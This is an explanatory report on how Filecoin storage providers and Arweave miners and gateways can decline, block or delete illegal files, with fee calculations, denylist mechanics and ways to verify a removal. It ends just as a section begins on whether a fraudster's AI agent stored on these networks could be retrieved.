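A search for a file's hosts may find Filecoin storage providers as well as ordinary IPFS nodes. An IPFS operator can delete a file at any time without penalty, but a storage provider has locked up money as a guarantee that it will keep its clients' data, and it loses part of that money if it deletes the data early. It also seals many clients' files together, so it may have to drop lawful files to remove an illegal one.

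### Sectors, proofs and collateral

A provider fills a sector, usually of 32 or 64 GiB, with files from one or more clients and then seals it. Sealing encodes the contents in a form unique to that provider and that sector. Sealing a 32 GiB sector takes hours, and so does reversing it. The designers made sealing slow so that a provider can't keep one copy, claim to have three, and generate the other two when checked.

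A provider has to unseal its sealed copy of a file before anyone can read it. Providers that want to deliver files quickly also keep an unsealed copy, but the protocol doesn't require one.

Every sector has a half-hour window each day in which the provider must prove that it still holds the sealed copy. The protocol picks ten random points in the sector, and the provider has to show that it has the data there. The check doesn't involve the unsealed copy or any download request, so a provider can pass every check for years without sending a file to anyone.

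The provider backs each sector with collateral in FIL, Filecoin's currency. Filecoin's specification sets this collateral, called the initial pledge, at 20 days of the sector's expected block rewards plus an amount that depends on how much FIL is in circulation. Block rewards are the new FIL that providers earn, roughly in proportion to the storage they commit. *Reduce pledge bias by allowing sector pledge to reduce to onboarding requirement* explains that the pledge stays the same from the day the provider adds the sector. The provider gets it back when the sector ends, minus any fees.

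If a provider misses a daily proof, the sector becomes faulty. The provider can repair it, but each further day of failure costs 3.51 days of the sector's expected rewards. After six weeks of failure, the protocol ends the sector and charges a termination fee, which a provider also pays if it ends a sector early.

Filecoin (2025) announced in April that the termination fee would be 8.5% of the pledge, except for very young sectors and edge cases. The old formula depended on network conditions when the provider added the sector. A participant in *Simple termination fee*, the public discussion of the change, found that some of the oldest sectors had fees of more than 200% of their pledge. He proposed 8.5% because it was close to the recent average.

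Some participants wanted to abolish the fee, or to make providers wait a period such as ten days before withdrawing their pledge. Another pointed out that ending a sector must cost more than a fault, or a provider with a damaged disk would save money by dropping the sector instead of repairing it. A revised version of the proposal adopted this condition and allowed a lower fee for sectors less than 140 days old.

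### What it costs to remove 1 GiB

Suppose a 32 GiB sector holds 1 GiB of pirated films from one client and 31 GiB of weather records and museum scans from others. The provider added the sector 200 days ago, so the full termination fee applies.

The pledge varies with network conditions. *Data termination penalty design sketch*, a planning note for Filecoin's developers, gives the April 2023 pledge as 2.171 FIL for 32 GiB of data earning the highest reward rate. The table combines that pledge with today's 8.5% fee.

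| Item | Calculation | FIL |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge for the sector | April 2023 figure | 2.171 |
| Termination fee | 2.171 × 0.085 | 0.185 |
| Collateral for the deals themselves | April 2023 figure | 0.009 |
| Total loss | 0.185 + 0.009 | 0.194 |

Deal collateral is a small extra deposit that Filecoin's built-in market requires for each storage deal. In the planning note, it equals 2.4 days of the sector's rewards, so one day's reward is about 0.0037 FIL. The termination fee therefore equals about 50 days of rewards. Under the April 2023 rules, the fee for the same sector was 0.333 FIL, so the reform made this removal about 45% cheaper.

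The pledge in late 2026 may be higher or lower. The specification caps it at 1 FIL per 32 GiB of "power", the weighted measure of storage that determines rewards. A 32 GiB sector with the highest weighting counts as ten times its size, so its pledge can't exceed 10 FIL and its termination fee can't exceed 0.85 FIL.

A provider that deletes the sector and simply stops proving it pays more:

daily fault fee = 3.51 × 0.0037 ≈ 0.013 FIL

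fault fees over six weeks = 42 × 0.013 ≈ 0.55 FIL

The termination fee then brings the total to about 0.73 FIL, nearly four times the cost of terminating the sector immediately. The fault fees alone exceed the termination fee after about 14 days. One participant in the fee discussion wanted this to happen after about seven days, so that clients could rely on providers to terminate bad sectors promptly instead of leaving them faulty.

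### Declining the deal

A provider that recognises the films before accepting the deal can decline it. The provider then pays no fee, never stores the films, and can put the other clients' data into a sector without them.

BitScreen, a filter by the policy studio Murmuration Labs and the engineering firm Keyko, automates refusals for providers that use Lotus, one of the main Filecoin programs. When a client proposes a deal, BitScreen declines it if the CID of the client's data is on the provider's list. Providers can write their own lists, keep them private, publish them or import someone else's. They can also make exceptions, so they don't have to abandon an imported list over one disputed entry.

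Imported lists need regular checking because their owners can switch them off for every subscriber or delete them. A deleted list stays visible in subscribers' accounts with the label "Orphaned" but no longer filters anything.

BitScreen checks the CID of the client's whole upload. If the client puts a listed film in a folder with other files, the folder has a different CID and will probably pass. This kind of filter also misses encrypted films and films that nobody has reported yet.

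Until October 2026, clients also faced checks. Under a programme called Fil+, providers earned ten times the normal rewards for storing data from approved clients. According to Filecoin's *Solstice* (2026), clients had to go through reviews and compliance checks to obtain datacap, a credit confirming that their data was legitimate. The Solstice reform of the reward system abolished Fil+. Chan (2026) reported in *Filecoin Network 2026 Overview & Update* that Filecoin's community accepted the reform in September, and EconoTimes' *Filecoin Model Estimates 75% Drop in Daily Vesting-Related FIL Inflows* (2026) dates the upgrade to 19 October.

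Every new sector now earns the tenfold rate without a review. Providers that want to know who their clients are have to ask for themselves. Ending the reviews probably did little to weaken content removal, because they were meant to identify useful data and, according to Filecoin's own account of the reform, had created opportunities for gaming.

### Keeping the data but refusing to deliver it

Most complaints arrive after the provider has sealed the sector. The easiest response is to stop delivering the disputed files and continue the daily proofs. BitScreen can also decline requests for a CID on its blocklist that the provider already stores.

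The sector remains intact, so the other clients keep their storage. The provider still earns block rewards, including the part that comes from storing the films. It pays no extra fee, only the daily fee per sector that Filecoin introduced in 2025, which it would owe anyway.

This stops the public from getting the films from this provider, but not from anyone else who has a copy. The provider can reverse this at any time by taking the CID off its list. Someone assessing the removal should therefore record that the provider still has the films but refuses to deliver them.

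A refusal may satisfy the rights holder of a pirated film, but it is a poor response to child sexual abuse material, which is a crime even to possess in many countries.

### Deleting the readable copy

If the provider keeps an unsealed copy, it can delete the films from that copy as well. The sealed copy still passes the daily proofs, so the provider's income and the other clients' storage deals don't change. But if it deletes the entire unsealed copy, the museum will have to wait hours for its scans while the provider unseals the sector.

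Deleting the unsealed copy of the films makes the provider much less likely to deliver them by accident. But the sealed copy still contains the films, and the provider can recover them with a few hours of computation. To comply with an order to destroy the films, the provider would have to delete the sealed copy too.

The provider can't cut the films out of the sealed copy either. Sealing leaves each file at a fixed position in the sector, so the provider could find and erase the right 1 GiB. But the chance that all ten points in a daily check would miss the gap is only:

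(31 ÷ 32)¹⁰ ≈ 0.73

The sector would fail on about 27% of days, and the provider could not repair it without putting the films back.

Encryption offers another way to make stored data unusable. Chan reports that Akave, which sells business storage on top of Filecoin, has added a separate encryption key for each file. If whoever controls a file's key destroys every copy of the key, the sealed data becomes unreadable without any change to the sector. This doesn't help with films that a client uploaded unencrypted.

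### Ending the sector early

To destroy the sealed films without waiting, the provider has to end the whole sector and delete it. In the example, this costs about 0.19 FIL, and the sector stops earning rewards. The fee is the same whether the illegal material fills 1 GiB or all 32 GiB.

The weather records and museum scans lose their storage too. Before ending the old sector, a careful provider can extract those files, agree new deals with their owners and seal them into another sector, so the other clients always have a copy. The provider has to pay for the computing and lock up a new pledge, but since Solstice the replacement sector no longer needs fresh datacap to get the tenfold reward rate.

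Filecoin's public records help an investigator check a storage provider's claim that it deleted data. If the provider says it has destroyed the sealed copy but the sector still passes its daily proofs, the claim is almost certainly false. Once the provider ends the sector, the proofs stop, and the records don't show whether it wiped the disk or kept an unsealed copy elsewhere. An IPFS node produces no comparable proof of what is on its disk.

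Ending a sector may also lead another provider to make a new copy of the data. Since an upgrade in May 2026, smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) have been able to check whether a sector is active, how healthy it is and when it expires. Filecoin (2026) suggests using these checks for automatic renewals, storage insurance and contracts that start repairs when a sector lapses. If the films' owner uses a repair contract, another provider may store them soon after the first one drops them, so the complainant should look up the CID again a few days later.

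### Waiting for the deal to expire

A provider with no deadline for removing a client's data can refuse to deliver it and let the sector that holds it expire. The provider then gets its full pledge back, pays no termination fee and earns rewards until the sector expires. Other clients with data in the sector get the storage they paid for.

Waiting for a Filecoin deal or sector to expire can take a long time. The specification's table lists a minimum duration of 180 days and a maximum of 540 days for both, and a later rule change raised the maximum for new commitments to about three and a half years.

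The provider may not be able to drop the films when their deal ends. Suppose that deal lasts 300 days and the museum's lasts 540. From day 300 the provider no longer owes the film client anything, but the films are still part of the sealed sector, so the provider has to keep them for another 240 days to pass the daily proofs, unless it ends the sector early.

The provider also has to avoid extending the sector or accepting a new deal for the same data. Automatic renewal software would need an exception for the films' CID.

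### The proposal to waive the penalty

In *Spec for content policy implementation*, an issue in the Filecoin project's specification, ianjdarrow wrote that many storage providers, then called "storage miners", would need to remove illegal content and would lose part of their stake for doing so. A survey by early Filecoin contributors had found that most bad content is discovered only after someone has stored it, so screening content beforehand would not solve the problem.

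The issue also mentions "pretty obvious attack vectors". Presumably, one is that a client could pay very little to store illegal material and then report it, forcing the provider to either break the law or pay a penalty. In the example, 1 GiB of films would put a 32 GiB sector at risk.

ianjdarrow and two other contributors suggested a solution in three steps:

1. While negotiating a deal, the provider tells the client which blocklists it follows.
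2. The client accepts those lists or looks for another provider.
3. If the data later appears on one of them, the provider may stop proving it without a penalty.

Only lists that the provider named before the deal would count. This rule was meant to stop providers from dropping lawful files whenever the price of storage rose. The proposal left open whether the provider would keep the rest of the client's payment and whether the people who maintain a list could charge for it.

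The scheme would have been hard to build. A proof covers a whole sealed sector, so permission to stop proving 1 GiB of films is of little use unless the provider can also stop proving the other 31 GiB in the sector. The protocol would also have needed a reliable record of what each list contained at any given time. A provider could have named a list that it secretly controlled, then added any file it wanted to drop. A client who read the list of hashes before the deal could not have detected this.

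The waiver doesn't seem to have become part of the protocol. The issue shows no assignee or milestone, and Filecoin's announcement of the 2025 fee mentions no exception for illegal content. ianjdarrow also proposed *content-decider*, a voluntary screening system for IPFS. Before adding a file, node operators would check it against a service that combines several denylists. This doesn't help when a file is found to be illegal after it has been added, which is the situation the waiver was meant to address.

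A waiver would probably not have weakened the blockchain itself. *Motivation and design goals for termination fees* explains that the fees play no part in the network's security, as long as a provider that ends a sector pays at least one fault fee. Their main purpose is to discourage providers from abandoning clients. That is a good reason to be careful with exemptions, but it does not rule out a reduced fee if an independent body confirms that the material is illegal.

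Clients and providers can now write some of the proposal into their own smart contracts. For instance, a contract could free a provider from compensating the client for dropping a file on an agreed list. It could not cancel the 8.5% fee, which the protocol charges regardless of what the parties agree.

### Which lists providers use

The Filecoin protocol doesn't require providers to apply Bad Bits or any other list. Boost, a program many providers have used to deliver files, refused CIDs on Bad Bits by default, but operators could substitute a different list. BitScreen leaves the choice of lists to the provider. There seems to be no published count of how many providers use either program to filter content, so a complainant has to ask each provider.

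BitScreen's instructions ask users to enter the CID itself, but Bad Bits publishes only hashes, so a provider probably has to find out which CIDs the hashes stand for before adding them to BitScreen. A public BitScreen list would expose the CIDs of the abusive files on it.

BitScreen's developers didn't want providers to moderate more than their legal risk and values require. They expected providers in different countries to make different decisions about the same file. For example, a German provider may drop a file that an American provider lawfully keeps after reading the same complaint.

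Community rules also put some pressure on providers. Filecoin's *Code of Conduct* has a section on copyright and covers the project's public infrastructure, websites and events. People who break it risk expulsion from the community, but it can't force an independent provider to delete a sector and doesn't affect the provider's pledge.

Custom could also discourage providers from removing data. In its *Fil+ December 2025 Monthly Update*, the Filecoin Foundation asked allocators, the reviewers who gave out datacap, to check that providers had good retrieval scores and to test whether public data could be downloaded. A provider that refused many files after complaints might have looked unreliable in those tests, though that pressure ended when Fil+ did.

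Companies that sell storage on top of Filecoin, often called onramps, may be easier to deal with than providers. According to Chan, they handle contracts and compliance for large clients. An onramp can identify the customer and ask them to stop renewing the files, but it can't remove an individual file from a provider's sealed sector.

### Storage without sealing

Filecoin Onchain Cloud, which launched in early 2026, makes it much easier to delete a single file. It stores data in its original form, without sealing. ProbeLab's *Filecoin Onchain Cloud (FOC) Storage Performance* describes this as a departure from Filecoin's archival origins, because providers can start delivering the data in less than a second.

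Providers show that they still have the data through a method known as proof of data possession (PDP). Filecoin's *About PDP* sets out how it works:

1. The provider computes a tree of hashes over each piece of data.
2. A smart contract issues random challenges.
3. The provider answers with the hashes that link the requested data to the top of the tree.
4. The contract checks the answer on the blockchain.

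According to Filecoin Onchain Cloud's *Proof of Data Possession (PDP)*, the provider can't predict the challenges because the random numbers come from drand, a public service that several organisations run jointly.

The service uses data sets instead of sectors. Filecoin Onchain Cloud's *Foundations & Architecture* explains that when a client uploads data, a contract registers a data set, links it to one provider and sets up the client's payments for it. The museum's scans would be in the museum's own data set, so a provider could delete the films without affecting the scans. Deletion would also leave no sealed copy and incur no termination fee, because the films were never in a sector.

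The provider would lose the client's payments, which are small. Filecoin Onchain Cloud charges $2.50 per TiB (1,024 GiB) per month for each copy, plus $0.024 per month for each data set:

monthly storage price of 1 GiB = $2.50 ÷ 1,024 ≈ $0.0024

Even with the data set fee, the client pays less than three cents a month for one provider's copy of the films, so the provider has almost no financial reason to resist a complaint.

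A provider that deletes the films also needs to have them removed from the blockchain's record of the data set, or end its service for the whole set. Otherwise, random challenges will sometimes land on the missing films, and the provider will fail its proofs for everything else in the set. The contract behind the service determines who may do either and whether the client has to agree.

Clients must pay for at least two copies, so a complainant will probably have to deal with more than one provider. The PDP Explorer, a public website, can help the complainant check whether a provider has deleted the data. According to Filecoin, anyone can use it to look up the proof status and fault history of stored data. If a data set contains only the films and still passes its proofs a week after the provider promised to delete them, the provider has kept them.

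Onchain Cloud gives each piece its own CID, and a piece can be an archive of many IPFS files. In that case, the IPFS CID in a complaint will not appear in the record of pieces, so the provider first has to work out which piece holds the file.

### Proved but not delivered

PDP also tests whether a provider holds data, not whether it delivers it, so Onchain Cloud measures delivery separately. A program named dealbot uploads data to providers and tries to retrieve it. To be approved, a provider must pass at least 97% of its storage checks and at least 97% of its retrieval checks, with at least 200 checks of each kind. It may fail no more than 0.2% of its proofs over at least 500 proving periods. These are Onchain Cloud's conditions, and the Filecoin protocol doesn't enforce them.

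ProbeLab's *Filecoin Onchain Cloud (FOC) Storage Providers* published these results in November 2026 for four of the highest-ranked providers:

| Provider | Failed proofs | Successful retrievals |
|---|---|---|
| Cello | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ProbeLab | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Mongo2Stor | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Brown Storage UK | 0.6% | 99.8% |

Mongo2Stor failed more than 13 times as many proofs as the approval limit allows, but still delivered nearly everything dealbot requested. A few failed proofs are therefore poor evidence that a provider has deleted a file. With sealed sectors, it is easier to make the opposite mistake of assuming that a provider will deliver a file because it passes every proof, when a provider can do so and still deliver nothing.

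The retrieval scores also don't measure how providers treat abusive files. Dealbot uploads its own test data, so a provider could refuse every CID on Bad Bits and probably keep the same score. This helps removal because a provider can act on a complaint without risking its approval. But an investigator still has to request a particular file to find out whether the provider will serve it.

These figures describe a small part of Filecoin. Chan gives an annual rate of $59,327 for payments through Filecoin Pay, the payment system that Onchain Cloud uses, with 119 active payers at the end of August 2026. If all of that were spent on storage at the list price, it would buy about 1.9 PiB, counting every copy. The whole network once added more than 59 PiB of capacity in one day, according to Filecoin's announcement of Solstice. Some of that capacity may be empty, but most Filecoin data is probably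 still in sealed sectors, where ProbeLab's success rates don't apply and a provider can't delete one file without ending the sector.

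## How Arweave miners and gateways refuse data

An Arweave miner can delete one file and keep mining with the rest of the disk's data, whereas a Filecoin storage provider usually has to end a whole sector to destroy one file. The Arweave miner has no contract with the uploader and has put up no collateral for the file, so deletion costs only a tiny share of future mining rewards. How long a file lasts therefore depends on how many miners keep it, although Arweave's designers call its storage permanent.

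### What the blockchain keeps

If the fraudster uploads the fake timetable page to Arweave, the blockchain permanently records the page's 32-byte root hash but not the page itself, and nobody can rebuild the page from the hash.

Arweave treats all its data as one long sequence, called the weave, in which every file has a fixed position. If miners delete a file, they leave a gap and the other files stay where they are. Gaps also form when people pay for space but don't deliver the data. Arweave's *Hashrate*, a guide for miners, reports that the weave was only about 86% full in August 2024 for this reason. An investigator who finds a gap can't tell from the gap alone whether miners deleted a file or never received it.

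### How a miner's denylist works

A miner applies a content policy mainly through a denylist, which Arweave's documentation calls a blacklist. According to the manual for this feature, an operator can load lists from files on the node, web addresses, or both. Each line of a list holds one transaction ID, which identifies an upload.

The node rereads its lists while it runs. When it finds a new ID, it stops storing that transaction's data and deletes any it already has. According to the manual, this may take some time. The operator has to restart the node to add another file or web address as a source.

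A node automatically lifts its block on a page if the list's owner deletes the entry, if the list's web address stops supplying it, or if the operator restarts the node and forgets to name that list. The node could then download the page again from any miner that kept it, so a complainant should repeat the check some weeks after a successful removal.

Operators can also load a list of exceptions, which overrides every denylist. A miner who imports someone else's denylist with thousands of entries can use the exceptions to keep one disputed book.

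A miner can delete one file and still use the rest of its data, because each 256 KiB chunk is encrypted separately. The node encrypts, or "packs", the chunks before mining, in a form specific to the miner's address. Williams and colleagues explain that this stops a miner from passing off one stored copy as several. A packed copy of an illegal file is still a copy of it, because the miner can reverse the encryption.

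### Who writes the lists

The denylist is optional, and miners who don't set one up won't refuse any data. Arweave's *Transaction Blacklist* advises miners to use a content policy to protect their machines from material that may be illegal in their country. They can write a policy with the Shepherd tool, or add a line to the node's start command that loads a "not safe for work" (NSFW) list published by the Arweave team. Legal responsibility stays with the miner. Arweave's *Getting Started* tells miners to comply with local law, including data protection rules such as the EU's GDPR, and to consider getting legal advice.

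The team's denylist is probably the fastest way to reach many miners, since one new entry applies to everyone who loads it. Blockworks' *Token Transparency* (2026), a disclosure filed in July, identifies the company behind the protocol as Minimum Spanning Technologies Ltd., registered in London. The company maintains the account that publishes both Arweave's node software and the denylist. Arweave has no foundation and no organisation of token holders that could set a policy for everyone.

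A British court could perhaps order the company to add an entry, but the court could not make a miner in another country load the list. No one seems to have published a count of the miners who use the list or the criteria for what goes on it. "NSFW" usually refers to sexual or violent material, so the fake timetable page might not qualify.

Arweave's denylists contain readable transaction IDs, unlike the hashed entries in Bad Bits, so a miner should keep any entries for child sexual abuse material in a private local file.

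Williams and colleagues suggest that miners could also analyse the text, images and video they store. Such analysis could catch an altered copy of a known file, which would have a different transaction ID. The manual describes only lists of IDs, so miners would probably need additional software to scan content.

### Refusing one file in a bundle

Arweave miners produce a block about every two minutes, and each block holds at most 1,000 transactions. To fit in more files, bundling services combine uploads from many customers into a single transaction. Each file in a bundle, called a data item, has its own ID, and a bundle can contain other bundles.

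This makes it hard for a miner to remove one file. A complaint about the fake timetable page will normally give the ID of the data item, but the manual describes a denylist only for transactions, not for single items. The miner would first have to find which bundle contains the page and then add that bundle's ID to the denylist.

Suppose the page is in a 2 GB bundle with 5,000 other customers' files. If the miner blacklists the bundle, the node deletes all 5,001 files. The other customers lose one copy of their files, and if every miner did the same, they would lose the files themselves. A node stores data in chunks, so software could in principle delete only the chunks that contain the page, but this would also delete data from small files that share those chunks.

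If a bundle contains a phishing page, a miner may reasonably keep the bundle and leave blocking to the gateways, which can refuse a single item. A miner who finds child sexual abuse material in a bundle has less choice, because possessing such material is a crime in many countries.

The bundling service can best prevent the problem because it can reject a file before submitting the transaction. It may also know the customer. Williams and colleagues list miners, gateways and applications as places to apply content policies, but leave out bundling services. Some companies run both bundling services and gateways. ArDrive's *Terms of Service and Privacy Policy*, for example, cover its upload service, Turbo, as well as its gateways. After miners have confirmed a bundle, the service can't delete their copies, but it can refuse further uploads from the same customer and may be able to tell a miner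 which bundle holds the page.

### What a miner loses by dropping 1 GB

If mining rewards were proportional to the data a miner holds, a miner who dropped a file of size *s* from a store of size *D* would lose about *s/D* of their expected rewards. Arweave's *How Mining Works* gives the size of the weave as 373 TB in November 2025. A miner with a complete copy who dropped a 1 GB collection of pirated textbooks would then lose 1 ÷ 373,000, or about 0.00027%, of their expected rewards.

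The current rules make the loss about twice as large. Arweave divides the weave into partitions of 3.6 TB, and about once a second a miner's node does the following for each partition it holds:

1. It picks a random position in the partition, reads 2.5 MiB of data there and computes a set of hashes.
2. It picks a random position in the whole weave, reads another 2.5 MiB and combines it with the first results to compute a second set.
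3. It compares all the hashes with a threshold. A hash that passes lets the miner add the next block and collect the reward.

Hashes from the second set are 100 times as likely to win. To compute them, the miner needs the data at both positions. According to *Hashrate*, each partition is worth 4 hashes from the first set and 400 from the second under ideal conditions. If a miner holds a share *x* of the weave:

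expected reward is proportional to 4*x* + 400*x*²

A complete copy scores 404. Half a copy scores 2 + 100 = 102, which is only about a quarter as much. When a miner with a complete copy drops a small share *f* of the weave, the score falls by about 804*f*. As a proportion of the reward, that is:

loss ≈ 804*f* ÷ 404 ≈ 1.99*f*

The penalty has grown as Arweave's developers have changed the rules. The table applies three versions of the rules to 1 GB of a 373 TB weave. The first version comes from Arweave's yellow paper, an early technical description by Williams and colleagues, and the second comes from their 2023 paper.

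| Rules | Expected reward is proportional to | Loss from dropping share *f* | Loss for 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow paper | *x* | *f* | 0.00027% |
| 2023 paper | *x* + *x*² | 1.5*f* | 0.00040% |
| Current guide | 4*x* + 400*x*² | 1.99*f* | 0.00053% |

The first row is simplified. Under the yellow paper's rules, a miner needed an old block's entire contents to mine with it, so deleting one file made the whole block unusable.

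Under the current rules, a miner who would otherwise earn $10,000 loses about five cents by dropping the textbooks. If 14% of the weave is still empty, the loss is closer to six cents, because the miner starts with less data. Miners who hold only part of the weave also lose about 2*s/D* of their earnings, where *s* is the amount of data they drop and *D* is the amount they hold.

When a miner deletes a single file, such as a phishing page, the lost rewards are worth less than the time spent reading the complaint. The loss becomes a serious obstacle only with very large collections. A miner who dropped 1% of the weave, or 3.7 TB, would lose about 2% of their rewards, and one who dropped 10% would lose 19%. A miner might therefore hesitate to refuse a shadow library of that size.

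### Files that few miners want

A file that nobody wants usually disappears from IPFS but is likely to stay on Arweave. An Arweave miner who wants the full reward copies the whole weave without judging each file. The incentive to copy any particular file is tiny, but copying it with the rest takes no extra effort, whereas refusing it requires a denylist entry.

Under the yellow paper's rules, all miners needed the same old block to compete for the next reward. A miner who had kept a block that others had deleted faced fewer rivals, so storing a file became more profitable when many miners refused it.

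Each miner now works through its own random positions, and a hash from a rare file counts no more than one from a common file. According to Arweave's version 2.6 specification, the aim is to encourage complete copies of the weave and a "flat" distribution, with about the same number of copies of every part. A miner still has a small incentive to fill any gap in its copy, but only if another node will supply the missing data.

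### When most miners drop the same file

If every miner dropped the textbooks, none would fall behind the others. Arweave adjusts the mining threshold every ten blocks, or about every 20 minutes, to keep blocks two minutes apart. Total rewards would stay about the same, and so would each miner's share. If the miners who drop the file have a share *q* of the network's mining power, each of them loses roughly:

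loss ≈ 1.99*f* × (1 − *q*)

The first miner to drop the 1 GB collection loses 0.00053% of its rewards. Once miners with 90% of the mining power have dropped it, the next miner to do so loses only 0.00005%. The last miner to keep the collection gains at most 0.00053%, so conviction or neglect is a more likely reason for keeping it than profit.

A removed file can return to the network if even one copy remains. New miners who download the weave without a denylist will also request the textbooks, and the last holder can supply them. Williams and colleagues mention that miners may sell one another disks already loaded with Arweave data, so a file could come back from an old disk even after every online node had deleted it.

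Confirming the removal is harder than on Filecoin, where providers have to prove every day that they still hold each sector. Each new Arweave block includes a proof containing a chunk of stored data, so a chunk from the textbooks would show that its miner still had that part of the collection. But miners add about 262,800 blocks a year. Even if all of them kept the full 1 GB, and counting one winning chunk per block, that would happen about 0.7 times a year:

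262,800 ÷ 373,000 ≈ 0.7

For a one-megabyte page, the average wait would be about 1,400 years. An investigator has to request the data from individual nodes instead, and a node that doesn't send it may still be storing it.

### From a majority vote to individual choice

Arweave's founders originally wanted the network to reject some material collectively. *Arweave Lightpaper* (Williams and Jones, 2018) called this a "democratic content policy". Each node could list file hashes or strings of text, and would never save anything that matched. If more than half of the network rejected a file, the whole network would reject it. The founders expected lists from people of many cultures to overlap only on a small amount of universally reviled material.

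The yellow paper explains how this vote was supposed to work:

1. Each node scans a new transaction and doesn't pass it on if it breaks the node's policy.
2. If another miner includes the transaction in a block, the objecting nodes reject the block.
3. The blockchain splits in two, and each side tries to extend its own version.
4. When one side gets ahead, the nodes on the other side switch to its version.

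If miners who objected to the file had 60% of the mining power, they could probably keep it out of the blockchain for good. With 40% they would probably fail, but each of them could still decline to store the file.

The same paper describes Arweave's content as "beyond the reach of any organisations or groups" that might conspire to censor it. That conflicts with the voting rule, which lets a majority reject a newspaper as well as abusive material. The paper points out that miners who reject too much lose rewards. This discourages careless blocking, but it would not stop a government with power over most of the miners.

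The Arweave yellow paper argues that letting nodes refuse data makes the network more resistant to censorship. An operator worried about one illegal file can delete it and keep storing everything else. Without that choice, some operators would have to shut down, and the network would lose their copies of every other file.

Williams and colleagues had earlier described a vote, but by 2023 they described a system in which every participant could set a content policy without anyone else's agreement. Miners now fetch a file's data after its transaction has entered a block, so a miner that objects to the file can accept the block and decline the data.

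In practice, denylists can rarely keep a file out of the Arweave blockchain, because nobody can list a transaction ID before the transaction exists. By the time someone complains, miners have usually confirmed the upload and begun to copy it. The denylist manual still describes the lists as a way for the network to "democratically reject" widely reviled content.

Under the present system, a miner can easily delete an unwanted file, but a majority of miners cannot easily keep one out if they accept everyone else's blocks. Each miner chooses transactions only for the blocks it produces. If miners with 90% of the mining power leave out the fake timetable page, the others still produce one block in ten, so the page gets in after about 20 minutes on average.

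### How many copies there are, and who holds them

The upload fee covers 20 copies for 200 years at current storage prices, according to Williams and colleagues. The protocol uses the 20 copies to set the price but doesn't require miners to keep exactly that many. The yellow paper reported a replication rate of more than 97%, but for a much earlier version of the network.

The network's total hashrate, the number of hashes its miners compute each second, gives a rough estimate of the number of copies. Arweave's *Hardware Guide* counted 103 partitions in November 2025, and each yields up to 404 hashes per second:

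number of copies ≈ network hashrate ÷ (103 × 404) = network hashrate ÷ 41,612

Twenty complete copies would produce about 832,000 hashes per second under ideal conditions. The result is an average for the whole weave, so it can't show how many miners still have the fake timetable page.

How easily data can be removed depends more on the number of independent operators than on the number of copies. A company that holds ten copies in its data centre can delete them all with one decision, but if three strangers in different countries hold one copy each, all three have to decide to delete it.

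Few figures show how concentrated Arweave mining is. MiningBoard's *ar.virdpool.com* showed five active miners in August 2026 in the pool that Arweave's guide recommends. A mining pool lets people with partial copies of the weave work together and share the rewards. The five miners together computed 131,640 hashes per second, equivalent to about three complete copies, or just over four if 14% of the weave was still empty. Five operators could therefore remove several copies of a file. MiningBoard doesn't give the pool's share of the network, and nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the other miners.

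The equipment needed suggests that relatively few operators hold complete copies of the weave. It fills 26 disks of 16 TB each, at four partitions per disk, and takes more than 34 days to download at one gigabit per second. The *Hardware Guide* reports that most miners coordinate several nodes, each with part of the weave. One operator may run all of those nodes, so a complainant may have fewer people to persuade than there are nodes.

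Miners also have a reason to keep their nodes reachable over the internet, because unreachable nodes mine much less efficiently, according to *How Mining Works*. A reachable node reveals its network address, so a complainant who can't identify the miner can still write to the company that provides the server or connection.

### Blocking at ar.io gateways

Most people with an ordinary browser reach Arweave through a gateway, which can block a single file in a bundle. AR.IO, a network of gateways run by different operators, explains the procedure in *Content Moderation*. The operator sends the gateway an authenticated command with the data item's ID, the reason for blocking it, and the source of the complaint or list. The gateway then refuses to serve the item, but miners keep their copies.

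Gateway operators can also block a name in ArNS, AR.IO's naming system, and the block still applies even if the owner points the name to another file. Each subname needs a separate block, so if a fraudster uses a name for a timetable page and a subname for a form that collects card details, the operator has to block both.

An operator can unblock a name with another command, but has to delete a blocked file's entry from the gateway's database by hand. If a list was faulty, the operator can use the source label to delete all of its entries at once.

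Each gateway operator makes these decisions independently, and AR.IO's instructions mention no list that all gateways must apply, so a complainant may have to contact every operator. An earlier version of *Content Moderation* warned that "overly restrictive content policies" could reduce a gateway's chance of receiving rewards from the network, but the current version omits this warning. Operators who remember it may still be reluctant to load a long denylist, though blocking one phishing page seems unlikely to count as overly restrictive.

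Nothing in Arweave's protocol prevents a file from being removed completely. AR.IO calls complete removal a "practical impossibility", which is a reasonable prediction for a file that many miners hold and few have blocklisted.

Applications can also filter content. A social network that stores its posts on Arweave can hide an abusive post from its users. The post remains available through other applications and gateways, so hiding it is useful mainly when most readers would find it through that one application.

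### The policy of arweave.net

The best-known gateway, arweave.net, seems to have no published content policy. Arweave's *Policies* lists only a privacy policy, and an automated scan in OffSeq's *arweave.net Security Report Summary* found no terms of service on the gateway's site. The operators may handle complaints privately.

Several security companies flagged the gateway arweave.net as malicious. In *False Positive*, an undated request, Jon Williams asked them to lift the warnings. He described the gateway as "neutral infrastructure", comparable to a cloud or internet provider, and argued that anyone can upload to Arweave and that the gateway doesn't control the content. His role is unclear, so the request may not represent the operator's policy.

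He was right that flagging the whole domain blocks lawful pages along with fraudulent ones, as happened with IPFS gateways. His comparison with cloud providers helps his case less, because large providers have abuse departments and remove customers' files. A gateway that can refuse individual items can block the reported pages and ask security companies to clear the domain, which is a better response than claiming neutrality.

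No figures seem to have been published for arweave.net's share of Arweave traffic. If most links lead there, a block by this one operator would stop most casual visitors. A complainant can test for a block by requesting the same ID from arweave.net and from an unrelated gateway. If only the unrelated gateway delivers the page, arweave.net may have blocked it or may have failed to find the data. Repeating the test can help distinguish the two.

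### No documented removals

No published case seems to show Arweave miners deleting a particular file after a complaint, or how many copies remained. The documentation explains how a node should delete listed data, and the existence of the team's list suggests that some miners have used it. Neither shows how often nodes delete data or how much of the network takes part.

Researchers could measure this without handling illegal material by uploading a harmless test file, asking willing miners to add it to their blocklists, and requesting every chunk from all reachable nodes before and after the miners do so. A second test with a file inside a bundle would show how much unrelated data the miners deleted with it. Until someone publishes such results, a complainant who learns that an ID is on the Arweave team's list can assume only that the team has told miners who load the list to drop the data.

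## Whether an AI agent's code and state would stay retrievable

An AI agent uses a language model to decide what to do, and its files can be stored on IPFS, Filecoin or Arweave like any others. Suppose the fraudster behind the fake timetable page used an agent to write such pages, publish them and text people the links. Police have shut down the server it ran on, and an investigator must find out whether anyone could still fetch the agent's files and restart it. While a phishing page may be a single file, an agent needs several parts, which differ widely in size and in how easily someone could replace them.

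### What an agent consists of

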